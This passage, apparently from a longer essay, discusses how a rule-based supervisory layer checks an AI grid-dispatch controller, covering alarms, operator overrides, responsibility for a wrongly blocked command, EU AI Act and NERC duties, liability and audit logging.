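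CISA also warns of skill erosion and recommends training people to check an AI's output against other sources, such as voltage readings or their own senses. Running the grid by hand for one shift in ten would preserve routine skills but give up a tenth of the AI's savings. Most shifts are calm, so operators also need to practice in a simulator that starts partway through a failed fallback, with some measurements wrong.

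The operator needs enough time to take over. Suppose the fallback holds the last approved schedule while demand rises by 2 MW a minute, and the grid has 40 MW of reserve. The reserve will run out in 20 minutes. A replacement plant takes ten minutes to deliver power, so the operator must decide within ten minutes of the fallback starting. An operator who is alerted at the start and needs eight minutes to understand the situation has two minutes to spare. If the alarm sounds only when half the reserve is gone, the decision is already due. The supervisory layer should therefore alert the operator as soon as a time-limited fallback begins.

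### What the control room should see

When the layer intervenes, the operator needs to know what the AI proposed, which limit was at stake, what the layer did instead and how long that will last. Take the shortage in the dispatch example, when G1, the distant plant, and G2, beside the town, left 20 MW for a battery to cover. Suppose the schedule starts at 14:00 and the battery holds 7 megawatt-hours. The screen could show this:

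| Item | Display |
|---|---|
| Proposed command | G1 220 MW, G2 30 MW |
| Limit at stake | If one circuit fails, the other carries 220 MW; its rating is 150 MW |
| Substitute now running | G1 150 MW, G2 80 MW, battery 20 MW |
| Time left | Battery empty at 14:21; decide on disconnecting customers by 14:19 |
| What to watch | G2 starts climbing again at 14:15 and should reach 87 MW by 14:17 |
| Not checked | Voltages after the loss of a circuit |

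The time to decide assumes that disconnecting 20 MW of customers takes two minutes. If G2 climbs as planned, it reaches 100 MW at 14:21 and the operator does not need to act. If it stalls at 80 MW, the operator can see this at 14:17 and still has two minutes to act. A message containing only "AI command rejected, battery dispatched" would omit the deadline.

The last row matters because people tend to read a green light to mean that everything is fine, so the layer should list the checks it left out or couldn't finish. The operator's screen should also show measurements that reach the screen without passing through the AI.

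Showing every intervention would soon make the operator's screen useless. Shamseldein's checker refused about 360 proposals an hour. Under EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to industrial alarms, about one alarm every ten minutes is manageable in steady operation. An alarm for each refusal would be about 60 times that rate. A better design records every refusal, shows the refusal rate as a trend, and sounds an alarm only when the operator has something to decide, the refusal rate is unusual, or the supervisory layer has stopped.

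CISA advises operators to learn the ratio of false alarms to real ones. At the error rates used for testing, ten of every eleven interventions are unnecessary, and people who learn this will want a way to overrule the supervisory layer.

### Whether operators may override the layer

The case for an override is that the layer can be wrong in ways only a person can see. Its rating for a line may be out of date, or its only sensor may be faulty, as on the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed. In an emergency, enforcing even a correct limit can do more harm than exceeding it. Running a circuit at 170 MW for six minutes may be much better than disconnecting a town, but a layer that has only the normal rating of 150 MW would block it. It is also hard to hold operators responsible for a grid if they cannot act on what they know.

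However, an override removes the protection when people are most hurried, and the added risk is large even with very good operators. Suppose operators may override any refusal and judge 95% of them correctly. Each year they would release nearly 1,000 of the 1,050 harmless commands that the layer blocks, saving about $175,000, but they would also let through about five of the 105 dangerous commands. The layer alone misses one every nine and a half years, so the override would let through about 50 times as many dangerous commands.

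An operator should be able to stop the AI and switch to ordinary control with one button and without anyone's permission, as long as the fallback is ready. Forcing through an AI command that the supervisory layer has refused is much harder to justify. If the layer keeps refusing harmless commands, engineers should correct the limit and test it again, because an operator who overrides it every day has in effect changed the limit without a test.

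It makes sense to let operators override the layer for their own commands, since they may have information it lacks. The layer should still check each command and display any limit it would break. A sensible rule would permit one command at a time, for a few minutes, after a second person agrees. Protection relays would stay active. Getting the second person's agreement takes perhaps a minute, which is too long for hazards that develop in seconds, but an operator couldn't make an informed decision that quickly anyway.

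Bypassing the layer should also disconnect the AI automatically, so that an operator who does this in an emergency doesn't leave the AI running the rest of the grid unchecked. Engineers should review each override within a day or so. If the operator was right, the layer probably has a wrong limit or a missing measurement, and it will block the same action again.

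## Who answers for the decisions

When an operator overrides the layer, investigators know who made the decision. Responsibility is harder to assign when the layer acts alone. Suppose the town in the dispatch example needs 250 MW. Two weeks earlier, crews raised the rating of both circuits from the distant plant, G1, from 150 to 180 MW each by fitting new conductors. The AI's grid data has the new rating, but the layer's data still has the old one. G2, the plant beside the town, can reach only 80 MW in time, so the AI proposes 170 MW from G1.

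The layer calculates that if one circuit failed, the other would have to carry all 170 MW, and it refuses the command. Because the battery is empty, the fallback holds G1 at 150 MW and disconnects 20 MW of customers, perhaps 15,000 homes, for 15 minutes. As in the earlier shortage, the interruption costs them $50,000. The next day an engineer finds the old rating and realises the AI's schedule was safe.

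The AI was right because of the new conductors, not because both circuits happened to stay in service. If the true rating had been 150 MW, the refusal would have been correct even though nothing failed.

### Tracing the refusal

| Party | Its part in the refusal | What would make it answerable |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplier | Its AI proposed a safe schedule | Very little |
| Layer supplier | Its layer correctly applied the rating it had | The instructions never mentioned that ratings need updating |
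| Engineer who set the limits | Left 150 MW in the layer | Someone had told the engineer about the new conductors |
| Utility | Kept two sets of ratings and chose the fallback | It had no procedure for updating both sets |
| Operator on shift | Saw the refusal and let the fallback run | The operator knew about the new conductors and had time to act |
| Regulator | Accepted the arrangement, or never asked about it | It knew of similar errors elsewhere and did nothing |

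Most of the responsibility probably belongs to the utility. The old rating caused the layer to block the controller's action, but people lost electricity as a result because of the fallback the utility had chosen. The automatic scheme from the dispatch example, which disconnects customers only after a circuit fails, would have kept the power on that day even with the wrong rating.

In the reverse case, crews replace the conductors on only one circuit, but the engineer enters 180 MW for both, in a file that the AI and the layer share. The AI proposes 170 MW, the layer approves it, and the new circuit fails. The old one overheats and trips, and G2 cannot supply the town alone, so all 250 MW of demand loses power. The AI supplier then has to explain the proposal, and whoever designed the system has to explain why the AI and the layer relied on the same file.

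The engineer's error is much the same in both cases, but the second cuts off more than twelve times as much demand. Philosophers call it moral luck when people attract more or less blame depending on consequences they did not control. A utility that investigates only blackouts will miss the chance to find the same weakness after an unnecessary refusal, when less harm has been done.

### Whether anyone is responsible

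In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for a machine only if they can predict and influence what it does. Once a machine changes its behaviour by learning, its manufacturer and operator may be unable to do either. He concluded that nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to deserve blame for them.

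Other philosophers reject this conclusion. Daniel Tigard argues that the ways people hold one another to account are flexible enough to cover such machines. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that the problem is a lack of control, and that people are responsible if they use a machine without first securing enough control over it.

A simple supervisory layer strengthens the second reply. The layer responds predictably even if the AI's proposal is unpredictable, and a person chose the number that caused the refusal. The incident is closer to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to single out anyone. Matthias's gap could return if the layer were itself a neural network, or if the AI found a hazard that nobody had listed. Even then, the utility would have to justify giving the AI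 direct control despite knowing that its list of hazards might be incomplete.

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who, in practice, takes the blame for an automated system that the operator barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447. In the grid incident, the log would record that a named operator acknowledged the refusal and did nothing, but it might not record that the operator had no reason to doubt the rating.

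Sometimes the operator deserves blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. A grid operator should be judged on whether they had the information, time and authority to act, and the operator in the incident lacked the information.

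Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer a standard for designers, which they call meaningful human control. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

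Neither condition requires a person to approve each command, so a layer that checks ten commands a second could satisfy both. In the incident, the layer failed the tracking condition because it responded to a rating that was no longer accurate. It also failed the tracing condition if nobody at the utility was in charge of the layer's ratings.

The main difficulty with this standard is deciding whose reasons count. Customers want uninterrupted power, line crews want safe equipment and the utility wants low costs, and the theory does not rank these interests. The standard is also hard to test. To make it more practical, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed properties that designers can check. One is that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, so a utility should not hold its operators responsible for line ratings they cannot check.

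### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. In electricity supply, these are systems intended as safety components in its management and operation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that solely optimises performance or efficiency qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

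The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that the user must be an organisation that a member state has designated as a critical entity. The same AI would therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out. Having a person approve the AI's output does not by itself change the AI's classification. The draft dates from May, before the new definition. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

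For a designated utility, the likely result is:

| Component | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that forecasts demand | No | The draft lists it as an example outside the class, if separate systems handle safety |
| AI that sends dispatch commands | Probably | Its failure could endanger people |
| Supervisory layer with fixed rules | No | It is not an AI system under the Act |
| Supervisory layer that is a neural network | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent harm |

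The Act's definition of AI is limited to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. Most of the supervisory layers that engineers can fully verify therefore fall outside the definition.

The dispatch AI is the uncertain case, because none of the draft's electricity examples is an AI that sends commands to power stations. The closest comparison is with road traffic, where an AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but one that analyses traffic without triggering changes is not. An AI that changes the output of power stations is more like the one that adjusts traffic lights. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a German trade report, also counts AI that ensures load distribution and grid stability as high-risk.

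A supplier could argue instead that the AI is not high-risk, because the draft includes an instruction to consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm, and a good supervisory layer is meant to do that. If regulators accepted this, the high-risk rules would cover neither the AI nor the layer, which isn't AI. The draft has a rule against splitting a system to avoid classification, but it covers combinations of AI systems, not an AI combined with a conventional program.

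This would be a poor result, and utilities shouldn't count on it. The regulation's test is whether the AI's failure would endanger people, and it does not mention backups. The argument also depends on the layer working, which the incident calls into question.

### The duties and their delay

The EU AI Act requires the supplier, or "provider", of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The system must also record events automatically. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based.

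As the deployer, the utility must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The deadline for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure is two days. A 15-minute disconnection probably wouldn't count, since the utility can reverse it. The customers couldn't use the Act to demand an explanation either, because the Act's right to an explanation excludes critical infrastructure.

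A utility can also become a provider, for example if it controls the grid with an AI sold for forecasting. Under the July regulation, the original supplier must then share documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the AI into a high-risk system. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on the information and help they will give. That agreement may be the Act's main effect on the supervisory layer's supplier. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to settle testing, logging, model updates and incident support in their contracts as well.

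None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July regulation moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. As of October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a utility retrains such a system every month, its exemption depends on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

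If the incident had happened in 2028, the Act would have required a log from the AI but not from the rule-based layer, even though the AI was right and the mistake was in the rule-based layer.

### Who pays for the damage

The EU's revised product liability directive covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. A person who suffers injury or property damage can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A utility can take on the manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies an AI and the supplier does not control the modification.

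These rules would do little for people in the 15,000 homes. They do not compensate people for inconvenience or businesses for lost trade. Spoiled food in a freezer is property damage, but the layer worked as its supplier intended, and the utility had failed to update the rating.

A missed intervention is more likely to lead to compensation than an unnecessary one, especially if it causes excessive voltage. The directive treats electricity as a product, as the old rules did. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network operator liable under those rules for damage that an overvoltage had caused to household appliances. Customers who lose power unnecessarily will find it harder to recover their losses, so a supplier worried about claims has a reason to make its layer too cautious.

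American law can also leave customers with the loss. A tenant who fell on dark stairs during the 1977 New York blackout sued Consolidated Edison. Another court had already found the company grossly negligent, but in 1985 the state's highest court rejected the claim because the landlord, not the tenant, had the contract for electricity in that part of the building.

### Duties under North American reliability standards

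NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. They place duties on registered companies, whatever software they use. A company can hire a supplier to perform a task, but it can't transfer responsibility for meeting the standard. US penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

Several standards would bear on the incident:

- TOP-001 requires the transmission operator to act to keep its area reliable, and to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes.
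- FAC-008 requires the owners of lines and power stations to determine the ratings of their equipment by a documented method.
- FAC-014 requires the transmission operator to set the grid's operating limits according to the regional coordinator's method.
- PER-003 requires certified people in the control room.

Disconnecting 20 MW would not in itself break these standards, because operators must be able to shed load to protect the grid. The out-of-date rating is the more likely violation. Investigators would ask whether the owner had determined the new rating correctly and passed it to the operator on time. Wrong ratings are a realistic danger. In 2010 NERC asked transmission owners to check their ratings against field conditions, after learning of discrepancies it thought might be widespread.

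This division of duties is clearer than the EU's in one respect, because responsibility for the rating does not depend on whether the layer counts as AI. But the standards were not written for learned controllers, and they do not specify an acceptable rate of missed interventions for a layer.

### What audits have found

Audits have so far found very little about AI in direct control of grids. The New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry on 17 September 2026, giving electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI and disclose their policies. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that utilities will then have to report twice a year. In its order, the commission warns of hallucinations, configuration errors and brittle software, but these warnings are not findings from the utilities' replies. The known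 uses are mostly outage prediction, inspection and customer service, according to Utility Dive.

The order defines AI as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Read literally, this definition could include a rule-based supervisory layer, which the EU definition leaves out. Whichever definition applies, a utility that lists its AI controllers should also list their supervisory layers, because a regulator can't judge the risk of one without the other.

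*Ofgem AI assurance call for input consultation response*, by the Chartered IIA (the professional body for internal auditors), reports that some British energy companies have AI policies, committees and registers, while others are less advanced. *AI Reg Lab* (2026), by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, recommends keeping an auditable record of how AI produces its outputs and how people use them. Its advice concerns investment decisions, where people have weeks to question a recommendation. Neither document measures whether a company can explain what its AI did in a control room.

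An auditor could pick 60 of a year's refusals at random and ask the utility to reconstruct each one. If the utility could reconstruct all 60, the auditor could be 95% confident that it could reconstruct at least 95% of the year's refusals, by the same $3/n$ rule that applies to missed interventions.

### Reconstructing a decision

To explain the refusal, investigators need records from the AI, the layer and the control room, with clocks that agree:

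| Record | In the incident |
|---|---|
| Measurements that the AI and the layer each received | Demand of 250 MW in both |
| Limits in force, with the source and date of each | 150 MW in the layer; 180 MW in the AI's data, two weeks old |
| Versions of the AI, the layer and their grid models | The exact files in use that day |
| Proposed command | G1 170 MW, G2 80 MW |
| Failed checks | One circuit would carry 170 MW, 20 above the layer's limit |
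| Executed command and fallback | G1 150 MW, G2 80 MW, 20 MW of customers disconnected |
| What the operator saw and did | Each message and action, with its time |
| What happened next | Both circuits stayed in service; power returned after 15 minutes |

With these records, engineers can rerun the decision and change one item at a time. If they change 150 MW to 180 MW, the layer passes the command. If they keep 150 MW but switch to the automatic scheme, the layer still blocks the command, but no customers lose power. The rerun shows that either change would have prevented the disconnection, but it can't determine how much blame each decision deserves.

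Storage is cheap enough to keep a record of each decision. Recording 17,000 checks for each of the 105,120 dispatch decisions in a year takes about 14 gigabytes, at eight bytes a number. Storing the same checks for each of 5,000 possible losses would take about 70 terabytes, so it is better to keep the inputs and recalculate the checks. Shamseldein's frequency controller makes 315 million decisions a year, but each adds only about 700 new numbers to its input, so a year of inputs takes less than two terabytes.

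The records also need protection from tampering. EEPower's *Arizona's AI docket previews what utilities will need to prove*, an industry opinion piece, calls for a tamper-proof audit trail. One method gives each record a short code calculated from its contents and the previous record's code, so that altering an old entry would change every later code. An outside organisation should hold copies of the codes, or someone could alter a record and recalculate all the codes that follow.

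Six months is too short to keep evidence of serious incidents. Under the product liability directive, people can generally bring claims for up to ten years after a product enters the market. Utilities should keep the full record of any incident that harmed customers, and the software needed to rerun it, for at least that long.

### Who may change a limit

Only people who know the reason for a limit should be allowed to change it. The owner of a power line determines its thermal rating. The grid operator sets limits that depend on the whole network, such as the maximum flow under the N-1 rule. The engineers responsible for the supervisory layer set the margin for errors in its model. A public authority still decides the order in which customers lose power. The AI supplier may only report that a limit looks wrong.

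Someone also has to make sure that a change in one place reaches the others. Antukh (2026), in *When AI Meets the Power Grid*, recommends a single owner for the gap between IT rules and the safety standards for physical equipment. The supervisory layer needs such an owner, with the authority to take the AI out of service. In the incident, the crews knew about the new conductors and the engineer knew how to update the layer, but it was nobody's job to tell the engineer about the conductors.

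A change from 150 to 180 MW could go through these steps:

1. The line's owner submits the new rating with the conductor data and the date it takes effect.
2. A second engineer calculates it again from the original data, without copying the first result.
3. The layer's owner runs last year's proposals through the layer with both ratings and examines every decision that changes.
4. Someone outside the team that benefits from the savings approves the change.
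5. Two people install it, send the layer a command for 185 MW and confirm that it refuses.

The fourth step matters because the new rating lets the utility shift up to 30 MW of generation from the expensive plant to the cheap one, which saves $900 an hour. A manager whose bonus depends on fuel costs should not make that decision.

In an emergency there is no time for all this. If a crew reports damage to a line, the operator should be able to lower its limit at once, after a quick check that the fallback will still work at the lower limit. Engineers should review the change the same day, because a limit that is too low can also disconnect customers. Raising a limit is more dangerous, so the operator should choose only from ratings engineers have approved in advance, such as 170 MW for ten minutes. The layer should restore the normal limit when the time runs out, and warn the operator early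 enough to reduce the flow first.

The utility should also check every day that the AI's limits match the layer's. If they differ, someone has to find out which set is wrong. In the incident, an alarm reading "150 in the layer, 180 in the AI's data" would have given the engineers two weeks to investigate.
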